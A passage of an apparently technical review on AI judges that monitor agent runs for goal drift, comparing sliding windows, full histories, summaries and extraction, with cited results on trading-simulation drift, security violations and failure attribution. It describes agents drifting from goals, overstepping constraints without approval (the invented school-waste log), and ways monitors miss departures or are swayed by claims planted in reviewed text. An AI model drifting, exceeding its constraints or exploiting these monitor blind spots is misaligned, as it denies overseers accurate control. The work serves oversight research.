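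Different kinds of violation also tend to occur at different times. Unauthorised data access peaks between 20% and 50% of the way through a run. Agents tend to extend the task or continue for too long at 60% to 80%, and unauthorised tool use peaks after 70%. In a long run, a window that keeps only recent steps would have dropped the opening instructions before these later violations occur. The early data access is a problem mainly for a judge that sees only the last few steps of a finished run, because a judge that rates every step as it happens has a chance to catch it.

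### Required work that never happens

A window can show that an agent did something, but it can't show that the agent never did it. If an agent must run the tests before it publishes its code, and the last ten steps include no test run, the agent may have run them earlier or not at all. (The *iOSWorld* judge that rated one step at a time got round this by pooling its verdicts over the whole run.)

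Arike and colleagues' stock-trading simulation measures this kind of drift directly. A language model manages a fund's portfolio, and each round covers one quarter. The model receives news and growth forecasts, then uses tools to check companies' emissions and trade stocks. Companies with high emissions grow much faster, so the model has to choose between profit and the climate.

In the pressure tests, the agent has a single goal, such as minimising emissions, and for 30 quarters it receives emails and articles that argue for the opposite one. In the goal-switching tests, which are more relevant here, the agent's final goal is to minimise emissions, but it must first maximise profit until the fund holds $5 billion. It must then immediately put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones. No message announces the switch, so the agent has to look up the fund's size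 itself. The profit phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters and leaves more than 95% of the portfolio in high-emission stocks. The emissions phase lasts ten quarters.

There are two scores, and both compare the test run with a baseline run in which the agent starts without any holdings and pursues the emissions goal throughout:

drift by action = max(0, φ_b − φ_e)

drift by inaction = max(0, ψ_e − ψ_b)

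φ is the share of the available money that the agent invests in low-emission stocks, and ψ is the share of the final portfolio that remains in high-emission stocks. The subscript e stands for the emissions phase of the test run and b for the baseline. If the agent invests 80% of its money correctly in the baseline and 60% in the test, its drift by action is 0.2. Unspent money also raises this score.

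Across models and conditions, drift by inaction was larger than drift by action. Claude 3.5 Haiku's purchases after the switch were almost perfect without added pressure, but it kept more of its old stocks the longer the profit phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong investments in 240 runs and showed only slight drift by inaction. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters.

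*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, all of which resisted the pressure almost completely. But when they took over a run that GPT-4o mini had started, many inherited its drift. In the longest goal-switching test, which ended with profit as the goal, most of the newer models recognised that goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the environmental stocks they already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

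Both studies calculate drift from the trades, without asking a judge to rate the steps. Still, the design makes it fairly clear that drift by action would show up in a single step, such as the purchase of an oil company's stock during the emissions phase. The judge would need to know the goal and which phase applies. It can tell the phase if the window includes a recent lookup of the fund's size.

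Drift by inaction is harder to see. The agent makes the right purchases every quarter, so a judge that sees only those purchases finds no fault. The drift becomes visible when the agent looks up its portfolio, because the result lists everything it still holds. Arike and colleagues print the log of one such quarter, in which the portfolio holds about $348 million in seven companies that emit carbon and $279 million in two that absorb it. The agent then puts another $5.3 million into each of the two absorbers, tries to buy two oil companies that turn out to be unavailable, and ends the quarter without selling anything.

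That quarter took eight tool calls, so a ten-step window could cover all of it and expose both kinds of drift. If the agent had skipped the portfolio lookup, the same window would not have shown the $348 million. Like the running total in the spending example, a portfolio listing reports the combined result of all earlier steps, however far back.

### Steps that each look correct

When the judge can't see the goal, or the goal is too vague to apply, it has to infer what counts as normal from recent behavior. If that behavior changes slowly, the judge's standard can shift with it.

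Suppose a support agent is told to keep its replies to about 100 words. Its first reply is 100 words long, and each later reply is one word longer than the last, so the 201st is 300 words long. Within any window of 20 replies, the longest is only 19 words longer than the shortest, which is too small a difference to look like a departure. A judge with the full history can see that the replies have tripled in length. A judge that has the 100-word instruction needs only the latest reply to see that it is too long. If the instruction just asks for short replies, the early ones help show what the agent first took "short" to mean.

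After an abrupt change, a judge that sees only recent steps can also mistake correct behavior for drift. In the first quarter after the switch in the trading simulation, the recent steps are purchases made for profit. A judge that treats them as the standard will approve another such purchase and may flag the correct move to low-emission stocks as drift.

Sometimes the goal is clear and every step is defensible, but together the steps produce a result that the goal forbids. In another insurance example from Kurady and colleagues, a person must review any application with three or more material problems, and the application in question starts with four. One component finds that two mismatched locations are the same property. Another matches an unclassified loss to a claim already on file, and a third decides that a discrepancy in floor area is too small to matter. One problem remains, so the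 application skips human review. A judge that sees only the end of this process sees an application with one problem and a correct decision to skip review.

Even the original count of four doesn't prove a departure here. Deleting an exact duplicate corrects an error, and an application that really has one problem needs no review. The difficulty comes from judgment calls, such as the decision about the floor area, that together settle a question no component had authority over. The judge needs the reason each problem disappeared, which a running count doesn't include.

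*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a paper from a workshop on multi-turn interactions, uses the term "intent drift" for conversations in which individual steps appear correct but the whole moves away from what the user wanted. It proposes an Intent Drift Score, which combines signals about meaning, structure and timing and never falls as the run gets longer. The score's correlation with human ratings was above 0.82 on dialogue and planning benchmarks. It also detected drift earlier than BLEU and ROUGE, but those are weak baselines because they measure word overlap with a reference text.

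A score that never falls keeps a record of early departures, which a window loses once the steps have passed, but it can't show that an agent has corrected itself. Menon and colleagues instead used the current portfolio to calculate drift, so the score returns to zero when the agent recovers. Their method is better for checking whether an agent is off course now, while a score that never falls is better for checking whether it has ever departed from its goal.

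### When a short window is enough

Many departures need no long memory. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built a dataset of 9,429 coding-agent runs, some of which contain a security violation such as leaking secrets or deleting a database. They tested a language-model judge with different amounts of history:

| What the judge sees | Violating runs caught | Of those, caught in time |
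|---|---|---|
| Current step only | 58% | 52% |
| 3 steps | 60% | 56% |
| 5 steps | 62% | 59% |
| All steps so far | 60% | 55% |

"In time" means the first flag came at the first violating step or at most three steps later. The five-step window did slightly better than the full history on both measures, but all the differences are small. The sufficiency condition predicts this result, because each violating run departs from its task at one specific step, often with an action that looks wrong by itself. The runs are also short, averaging 12.7 steps, so a five-step window covers much of a typical run.

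A window of only three steps can help predict whether a run will fail. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to make this prediction for coding agents, so that developers can stop runs early when they are likely to fail. The monitor checks a run at step 5 and then every three steps. It reads the number of steps so far and the last three actions with their results, cut to fit within 1,600 tokens. In training, every window from a run that eventually failed counted as a reason to abort, even if the window looked harmless.

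The main test used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. Of the 425 runs used to test stopping, 306 would have succeeded and 119 would have failed. Three larger models read the same windows for comparison:

| Monitor | Ranking quality (AUC) | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs kept | Cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained monitor | 0.622 | 5.0% | 99.0% | $0.44 |
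| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | 14.3% | 90.8% | $4.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 24.4% | 89.5% | $12.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 20.2% | 91.8% | $33.20 |

AUC here is the chance that, of two windows at a similar level of spending, the one from a failing run gets a higher failure score than the one from a successful run. Guessing would give 0.5, and the small model scored 0.491 before training. Three steps contain a usable but faint signal. At the chosen threshold, the monitor stopped only six of the 119 failing runs. On the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro, it stopped 43.5% of the failing runs, but also 27.8% of those that would have succeeded.

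Three steps can contain more signal than these figures suggest. When the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 5 reached an AUC of 0.747 on SWE-bench Verified from the same windows, against 0.561 for the small monitor. But its checks cost $127 and raised the cost of each solved task by about a third. The small monitor cost less, and with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it lowered the cost of each solved task by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified and by 24% on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost more than the agent's 425 runs would have cost without monitoring ($28.44).

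Liang and colleagues gave every monitor the same three steps, so their results don't show how much a longer history would have helped. The monitors also didn't rate adherence. They weren't given the task description, and without it a monitor can detect that an agent is struggling, but not that it is working smoothly on the wrong thing.

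## Does a judge given the full history take all of it into account?

The full history includes every earlier step, but the judge's rating may not depend on all of them. Suppose two histories, H and H′, differ in a single early step, and that difference changes the correct verdict on step t. The judge takes the early step into account if J(g, H, a_t) and J(g, H′, a_t) differ in the same way as the correct verdicts. This can't happen if a sliding window has dropped the step. How often it happens with the full history depends on the judge model, the amount of other text and the position of the step.

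Researchers have mostly tested this with tasks other than rating adherence, such as finding the error in the log of a failed run or answering a question about a set of documents. Early results on long logs were very poor. Current frontier models do much better, though small models can still lose a lot of accuracy as the text gets longer.

### Finding errors in long logs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models 148 agent runs from research and software tasks and asked them to identify the type and location of every error. Human annotators had found 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy on type and location of 18% for the research runs and 5% for the software runs.

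All three measures of accuracy fell as the runs got longer. The correlation with input length was −0.38 for finding the location, −0.30 for naming the type and −0.29 for doing both. A linear fit on length therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in finding the location and 8–9% in the other two measures. Some of the decline may come from text that never reached the judge, since the longest research run came to 7.5 million tokens and three of the eight models had context windows too small for the software runs.

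One of the error types, goal deviation, is close to goal drift. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected it fairly well (F1 0.70), o3 poorly (0.24) and o1 hardly at all (0.05 or less). Another type covers agents that lose track of earlier information or instructions. A judge can notice this only by comparing a step with older text. Nearly every model scored zero on it, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 0.18. Some error types had very few examples, so scores for a single type are rough.

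Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, set a narrower task using Who&When, their dataset of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The judge must name the agent responsible and the decisive step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The decisive step resembles drift onset, but it may be a mistake by an agent that is still pursuing its goal.

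GPT-4o read each log in one of three ways: all at once, one step at a time until it found a mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The short logs have at most 10 steps, and the long ones have between 5 and 130. These are the results when the judge didn't know the correct answer to the task:

| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
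|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

With the whole log, GPT-4o was best at naming the agent but worse than random choice at naming the step. If an answer within five steps of the right one counts as correct, however, the whole-log judge was right on 43% of the long logs, compared with 34% for the judge that read one step at a time. An answer that close would be good enough for a developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway, but not for a monitor that has to stop the agent at the onset.

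Zhang and colleagues also split the long logs into five bands by number of steps. Accuracy fell with length for all three methods, and in the top band, 93 to 130 steps, all three rarely found the right step. The whole-log method used about 17,000 tokens per log on average, so GPT-4o failed on text that fit easily in its context window.

In a combined method, the judge first read the whole log to name the agent, then checked only that agent's steps one at a time. This found the right step in 12.3% of the long logs, compared with 4.4% for the whole log alone and 7.9% for one step at a time. (These figures average the results with and without the correct answer.) The combined method used almost nine times as many tokens as the whole-log method.

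### Current models on the same logs

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on the Who&When task. They seem to have shown the logs one step at a time, since their figures for small models match those for that method. The short logs averaged 9 steps and the long ones 29.

A fair comparison between the two has to allow for luck, since a random choice among 9 steps is right more often than one among 29. The last two columns apply the kappa formula, with the random-choice figures from Zhang and colleagues as p_e:

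| Judge model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Corrected, short | Corrected, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 0.39 | 0.33 |

All five models did far better than GPT-4o on both short and long logs. The uncorrected scores were 7 to 26 percentage points lower on long logs than on short ones, but after the correction only GPT-5.6 Sol shows a large drop, and Opus 4.8 does slightly better on the long logs. The long-log percentages are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 logs, so one log changes a score by 3.6 points. With so few logs, the ranking of the models is unreliable.

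Opus 5 named the agent responsible for the failure in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones, even though a random guess is less likely to be right in the long ones. It evidently took in enough of the long logs to do this, but it still couldn't name the exact step in most of them.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, blame the redundant text in the logs. In their method, a language model only converts each step into a list of numbers, and a small network trained on labelled logs scores the steps. It was more accurate than the strongest alternative by 4.76% on the short logs and 10.35% on the long ones. This fits the idea that long logs are hard for language models in particular, but the training could also explain the larger gain. The score includes an adjustment for a step's position in the log, so the network can learn where faults usually occur in this dataset, which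 a judge without examples can't know.

### Longer runs are also harder runs

A judge can score worse on longer runs for reasons other than overlooking more. Agents often take many steps because the task is difficult or something has gone wrong, and such a run may contain several mistakes that are hard to rank. Human annotators find these runs harder too, so the labels may be less reliable. In Who&When, the short and long logs also come from different systems.

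The method can add a length effect of its own. A judge that reads one step at a time and stops at the first apparent mistake reaches the faulty step only if it hasn't already raised a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate on each step is f and errors are independent, the chance of reaching step t is

(1 − f)^(t − 1)

If the judge has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, it reaches step 10 without one in 63% of runs and step 100 in only 0.6%. Its accuracy on long logs would therefore be close to zero even if it judged each step as well as it does in a short log. Zhang and colleagues found that the step-at-a-time method lost accuracy especially fast as logs got longer, which is what this calculation predicts.

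To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to keep the question and the evidence the same and change only the amount of other text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) did this with 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, the model received one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and 9, 19 or 29 related passages that didn't.

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, applied similar controls to 59 models at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. How much a model lost depended heavily on the task:

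| Task | GPT-4o, 8K | GPT-4o, 128K | Llama 3.1 70B, 8K | Llama 3.1 70B, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a stated item | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| Answer from retrieved passages | 73.9 | 70.2 | 74.0 | 56.2 |
| Answer with citations | 45.4 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 7.5 |
| Rank passages by relevance | 86.9 | 50.0 | 83.5 | 24.5 |

Recalling a stated item is like a judge finding the rule "never edit files outside this folder" in the first message. Ranking passages is more like deciding which of 400 steps departed from the goal. The comparison is loose, and longer inputs also made the ranking task larger by adding passages. Still, a model that recalls a single item perfectly may not be able to weigh many items against each other.

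How well a model finds a relevant detail also depends on the text around it. Most models in *HELMET* scored either perfectly or close to zero when they had to find one odd sentence in unrelated essays. Tests with similar-looking distractors showed the differences between models much more clearly. An agent's history is full of such distractors, because a forbidden file edit looks much like the permitted ones around it.

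### Judges on texts of up to 64,000 tokens

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested current judges on long texts. Each item has a long context and two responses to a request, and the judge picks the better response, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. This task differs from rating an agent's steps. Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, returns probabilities without writing any text, as does JEV, the commercial scoring model from the ALFWorld experiment. The last column pools all items longer than 4K.

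| Judge | 4K (59 items) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) | 8K to 64K (157) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| JEV 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 65.6% |
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% | 56.7% |

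GPT-5.6 was right on 81% of all items and showed no steady decline. Kev-4B fell from 78% at 4K to 44% at 64K, but the 64K group had only 9 items, of which it got 4 right. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 14% to 79%, so it doesn't prove a further decline. Kev-4B's drop between 4K and 8K is better evidence because both groups had 59 items.

The groups contain different items, so the longer ones could simply be harder. Comparing two judges on the same items partly controls for this. GPT-5.6 beat Kev-4B by 5 percentage points at 4K and by 24 points on the longer items. If the long items were harder for everyone, GPT-5.6 should have lost accuracy too, but it lost only about 3 points. Harder items could still widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one for reasons unrelated to length. Either way, a small judge that works well on short runs needs a separate check on long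 ones.

Frontier models can also do worse on longer inputs. Opus 5.5 lost 10 points between the 4K items and the longer ones. GPT-5.6's result at 64,000 tokens is encouraging, but that length covers only about 43 steps of the invented run. The result can't show how the model would do at step 400, where the history is more than nine times as long.

Subramanian also had judges read 292 finished runs by web agents, with the reasoning at each step cut to 400 characters. The general-purpose models were good at detecting unnecessarily repeated actions (F1 of at least 84%) but poor at detecting unwanted side effects (F1 of 27% to 34%). Repeated actions leave evidence in many steps, whereas a side effect may be visible in just one. However, only 19 runs had side effects, and evidence may have been missing from some runs because the judges saw the content of only the final page.

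### Where the evidence stands

Besides the length of a text, the position of information within it may affect how well a model uses it. In their experiment with Wikipedia passages, Liu and colleagues kept the passages the same but changed the position of the one containing the answer. Accuracy was highest when that passage was at the start or end of the list and lowest when it was in the middle.

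The effect was large for the models of that time. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it received only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. When the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, accuracy could fall below the score with no passages.

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, traced the U to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weights earlier text as it produces the next token. They gave Vicuna, a small open model, 20 passages and measured the average attention to each. Passages at the start and end received the most, even after the researchers shuffled them, so the content couldn't be the cause. They modelled the attention to passage x at position k as

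attention(x, k) = relevance(x) + bias(k) + noise

To estimate how much position alone affects attention, they put a dummy passage at each position, measured the attention it received, and subtracted that from the attention given to the real passages. When the answer was in the middle of 20 passages, the passage containing it ranked in the top three by raw attention in 21% of cases and by corrected attention in 68%. Vicuna's attention therefore did reflect relevance, but the position bias outweighed it. Applying the correction while the model answered improved accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

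Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap in failed agent runs. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activations of seven small open models at the end of each step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe identified the faulty step in 29% of the long logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 7%. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at the end of a step reflects only the log up to that point. Apparently the model's activations contain information about the error by the end of the faulty step, but its answer doesn't reflect that information.

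The probe learned from labelled logs, which the prompted models didn't have, and this probably explains part of the gap. An intervention by Zheng and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They identified the attention components that tend to focus on the faulty step and fed the step those components focused on into the components that produce the answer. This improved step accuracy for all seven models on both short and long logs, but the models still gave the right answer in less than 40% of cases.

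The shape of the curve depends on a model's training as well as its design. A later paper with the same title, *Lost in the Middle* (2025), reports that training on tasks that require recall over the whole text makes models favour the start, while training on tasks that mostly need recent information makes them favour the end. Training on both produces the U shape. Models trained differently can therefore be worse at using different parts of a text.

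Several newer tests find no U-shaped accuracy curve when the question is a simple lookup. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on simple factual questions when the answer was in the middle of the context. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports no such weakness for Claude at up to 97.5% of its context window, on questions that named a drug, a target and an assay and had exactly one matching entry.

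Where an imbalance remains, models often use the start of the input least well. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that large models reading natural text usually recall the most recent part best. It compares recall near the question with recall at the opening, and in one of its cases recall is higher at the opening. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) describes similar variation in earlier work, including a 2025 result by Veseli and colleagues that the advantage of recent text dominates in longer inputs.

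The lookup results suggest that a judge can find something in the history when it knows what to look for, such as the user's approval of an email to customers. They are weaker evidence that it can find where drift began, because it can't look up the first departing step by name and must first recognise it as a departure. A judge that can search the log has the same difficulty. Frontier models used as classifiers also miss more in very long transcripts than in short ones, especially when the evidence is in the middle.

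### What each pattern predicts for drift

In a typical full-history prompt, the goal stands first, the rated step last and the drift onset somewhere in between. Each pattern of attention therefore affects different departures. To see how, let q be the chance that the judge makes use of a piece of text, and assume that it depends only on position and that the chances are independent. If a correct flag requires the goal, one earlier step and the rated step, then

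hit rate = q(start) × q(middle) × q(end)

If the rated step breaks a rule in the goal by itself, the middle term drops out. The chances in this table are invented:

| Pattern | q at start, middle, end | Rated step breaks a stated rule | Flag also needs an earlier step | Same, with the goal repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 81% | 73% | 73% |
| U-shaped | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 90% | 54% | 54% |
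| Recent text strongest | 0.60, 0.75, 0.95 | 57% | 43% | 68% |

A judge that follows the U-shaped pattern still takes the goal into account and catches plain violations, but it misses departures that depend on something in the middle of the history, such as a policy file the agent read at step 120. It can also raise false alarms, because it can overlook an approval there as easily as a prohibition.

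When recent text influences the judge most, the judge often fails to apply the goal. A full-history judge then behaves rather like one with a sliding window that excludes the goal, and it may use the agent's recent behavior as the standard. Repeating the goal after the history should help, since the judge gives the most weight to text there. The last column assumes that the judge relies on the repeated copy.

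Repetition doesn't reliably help a model use evidence in the middle. Liu and colleagues tried something similar by placing the question both before and after the text. Accuracy became almost perfect when the model had to look up a random code in a list, but the pattern in the Wikipedia test hardly changed.

The position of the onset in the prompt also shifts as the run continues. If drift begins at step 150 of the invented run, that step is the last thing in the prompt when the judge rates it. It is three-quarters of the way through the history at step 200, halfway through at step 300, and 37.5% of the way through at step 400. A judge that rates every step as it happens therefore has its best chance of noticing the onset when it rates step 150. With a U-shaped pattern, it would be least likely to use that step in later ratings around step 300.

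A judge that reads the finished run only once has no such early chance to find the onset. If the onset is in the middle third of the log, it is already in the worst place for the judge to find it. This matters most when each later step looks reasonable on its own and only the onset reveals the departure. If every later step also breaks a stated rule, the judge can miss the onset and still flag the run.

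### When the history itself has drifted

A long record of drift may also make further drift look normal to a judge that reads all of it. The evidence comes from agents, specifically the newer models that took over in the stock-trading simulation after GPT-4o mini had drifted. In the pressure test, Menon and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal. Models with a reasoning mode resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

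A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Sonnet with extended thinking switched in most runs, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. All of them had the new goal at the top of their context, so for some models the record of past behavior outweighed an explicit instruction.

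A judge that reads a drifted history may also relax its standard, but this is an inference, because Menon and colleagues tested no judges. If it does, it would give the same step a higher adherence rating after a drifted history than after an adherent one, even when the history doesn't change the correct verdict. The ratings would then stay high while the agent drifted further.

The effect may be weaker in judges. An agent has to choose its next action, and the easiest choice is to continue as before, whereas a judge assesses someone else's action, usually with the goal and instructions supplied alongside it. Earlier departures might even make the judge stricter, so that it flags adherent steps late in the run. The size of any effect on judges is also hard to predict, because Menon and colleagues found that inherited drift depended heavily on the environment when they repeated their work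 in a simulated emergency room.

Text in the material under review can sway some judges. Subramanian told judges to ignore any claim in a response that the response was correct, then added such a claim to the worse of two responses. This reversed 0.4% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts and 5% of Haiku 5.5's. For Kev-4B, it reversed 10% when the model compared the responses directly and 25% when it scored each one separately. An agent's remark that it is "still within budget" is a similar claim, and a full history may contain dozens.

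## What does a summary keep, and what can it hide?

A judge that overlooks details in a long history might do better with a shorter one that still contains the details that matter. Summaries tend to keep results and progress. Even if every sentence in a summary is true, it can hide a slow departure, because the departure consists of details that seem too minor to mention. Extracting answers to a fixed list of questions keeps only the details those questions cover.

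### Four ways to shorten a history

In the simplest procedure, a model reads all the earlier steps and writes a new summary each time the judge rates a step. The judge then reads the goal, the summary and the step. An omission doesn't carry over to later summaries, since each one is written from the full log. But the summarizing model has to read as much text as a full-history judge would, so this saves little money unless that model is cheaper than the judge.

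To avoid the rereading, software can keep one summary and rewrite it as the run grows:

S_new = W(S_old, steps since the last rewrite)

where W is the model that writes. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, tested this on coding agents. They waited until 31 unsummarized steps had built up, merged the oldest 21 into the summary and left the latest 10 as they were. On the invented 400-step run, this schedule would produce a summary after step 31 and another every 21 steps, 18 in all.

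Software can also shorten each step separately. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model shortens an agent's thought, its action or the result whenever that part exceeds 100 words or 1,000 characters. The system keeps every step in order. If every part were cut to 100 words, the invented run would take about 160,000 tokens at step 400, compared with 600,000 for the full history. But a model that shortens one step in isolation can't tell that a detail differs from an earlier step, so it may cut the word that shows a change. Experts scored the system's failure reports an average of 9.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the shortening by itself.

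Observation masking is a cruder version that needs no model. It replaces old tool results with a placeholder and keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in the trajectories of the coding agent that Lindenbauer and colleagues studied. If the invented run had the same share, masking all but the last ten results would leave about 110,000 tokens at step 400.

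In extraction, a model answers a list of questions about each step in the log, ideally giving the step number and quoting the words that support each answer. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, checks each step against the constraints that apply to it and records every violation with its evidence.

### How an omission becomes permanent

When a model updates a running summary, it receives the old summary and the newest steps, but not the steps that the old summary replaced. Suppose the agent reads a policy file at step 12 and the first summary leaves out the policy. The model writes the next summary from only the first summary and steps 22 to 42, so it can't restore the policy then or in any later summary.

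A fact that survives the first summary can still disappear from a later one. If each rewrite keeps it with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it survives n rewrites is

q^n

If each rewrite has a 95% chance (q) of keeping a fact, a fact from the first 21 steps has a 40% chance of staying in the summary through all 18 rewrites. With q = 98%, the chance is only 70%. These figures assume that the rewrites are independent, which they probably aren't, since a fact that one writer considered important may also seem important to the next.

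Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured a similar effect in agents that had to follow a rule stated earlier in the conversation. The agents never broke the rule when they could see the full history, but they broke it 78% of the time after four rounds of summarizing.

Distortions persist in the same way. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026; a different Chen) gives an example of a coding agent whose user wanted the calls to a function removed from one file and kept in another. In the summary, this became an instruction to remove the function everywhere, which the agent followed. A judge that took the goal from the same summary would have rated this as perfect adherence, while one with the user's original request could have caught the error.

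Omissions were more common than such distortions, making up about 90% of the summary failures in that study. A check for contradictions between the summary and the log can't find omissions, because a summary can leave something out without contradicting the log.

### A twelve-step example

Suppose a council changes its school lunch menu in January 2026 and asks an agent whether food waste fell. The agent must compare January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, measure waste by weight and include all six schools. This is the invented log:

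1. Finds the kitchen records of six schools.
2. Loads the weight of waste for January to March 2026.
3. Loads the weights for January to March 2025 and finds that two schools have no files.
4. Removes those two schools from both periods.
5. Checks the other four and finds that one school's scales were broken in February 2025.
6. Uses October to December 2025 as the "before" period instead.
7. Can't open the autumn weights, so counts the bins collected in both periods.
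8. Calculates the average number of bins per school.
9. Finds a fall from 11 bins a week to 9, or 18%.
10. Draws a chart.
11. Drafts a report headed "Food waste down 18% under new menu".
12. Saves the report and marks the task as finished.

The agent makes substitutions at steps 4, 6 and 7, each in response to a real gap in the data, without asking the council. The council wanted to know whether six schools threw away less food than a year earlier, but the agent finds out whether four schools put out fewer bins than in the previous term.

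Suppose the judge has to rate step 12. A model might summarize the first 11 steps like this:

> The agent located the schools' waste records and assembled data for the periods before and after the menu change. It resolved several gaps in the records, calculated weekly averages and found an 18% reduction. The report is drafted, with a chart, and only needs saving.

An extraction against the council's constraints could look like this:

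| Step | Schools | Measure | "Before" months | Council's approval of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goal* | *6* | *weight* | *Jan–Mar 2025* | |
| 1 | 6 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 6 | weight | – | – |
| 3 | 6, but 2 without 2025 files | weight | Jan–Mar 2025 | – |
| 4 | 4 | weight | Jan–Mar 2025 | none |
| 5 | 4 | weight | Jan–Mar 2025, one gap | – |
| 6 | 4 | weight | Oct–Dec 2025 | none |
| 7 | 4 | bins | Oct–Dec 2025 | none |
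| 8 to 11 | 4 | bins | Oct–Dec 2025 | none |

The summary supports a rating of adherent. Nothing in it conflicts with the goal, and saving the finished report is the obvious next step. A strict judge might answer "can't tell" because the number of schools can't be confirmed from the summary, but a yes-or-no rating doesn't allow that answer.

The extraction supports a rating of "departing" because the report the agent saves at step 12 breaks three constraints without approval. The extraction also puts the drift onset at step 4, which the judge could not have determined from the summary.

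A faultless run could have produced an identical summary, since it too might have filled gaps and found an 18% reduction. The judge would then be equally likely to flag either run, which can go unnoticed if only its hit rate on faulty runs is reported. When Mohammadi showed a judge only the request and the final reply, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs whose faults left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the clean versions of those runs exactly as often.

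The extracted table omits anything it has no column for. If the agent had opened a folder of staff medical records at step 5, the table would not show it, whereas a summary might have mentioned it. The table also leaves out the agent's reasons, which a judge may need when a change was only a correction.

### Does extraction improve ratings?

The strongest result in favour of extraction comes from *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether web agents' answers were based on what the agents saw. This differs from adherence, because an agent can pursue the goal it was given and still guess the answer. For each of 220 tasks, people listed the facts an agent would have to see on the website to answer reliably.

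The judging has three stages. First, a model transcribes each screenshot, along with visual details such as badges and the content of photos. It must not assess success or compare the page with the agent's answer at this stage. Next, it matches the transcript to the listed facts and to the claims in the answer. Finally, the judge receives only the matched passages and decides whether they support each item.

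In one run, an agent recommended a Coursera certificate to a beginner without leaving the home page. The transcript contained the course's name but nothing about its level, so the recommendation was unsupported. A summary might well have reported that the agent found a suitable course.

Nam and colleagues compared this method with three that show the judge the screenshots themselves. The judge model and the runs stayed the same. Each run received one of four labels, which separate failed tasks, answers without the required evidence, answers that claim more than the evidence supports, and fully supported answers. The table gives the agreement with human labels:

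| What the judge sees | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
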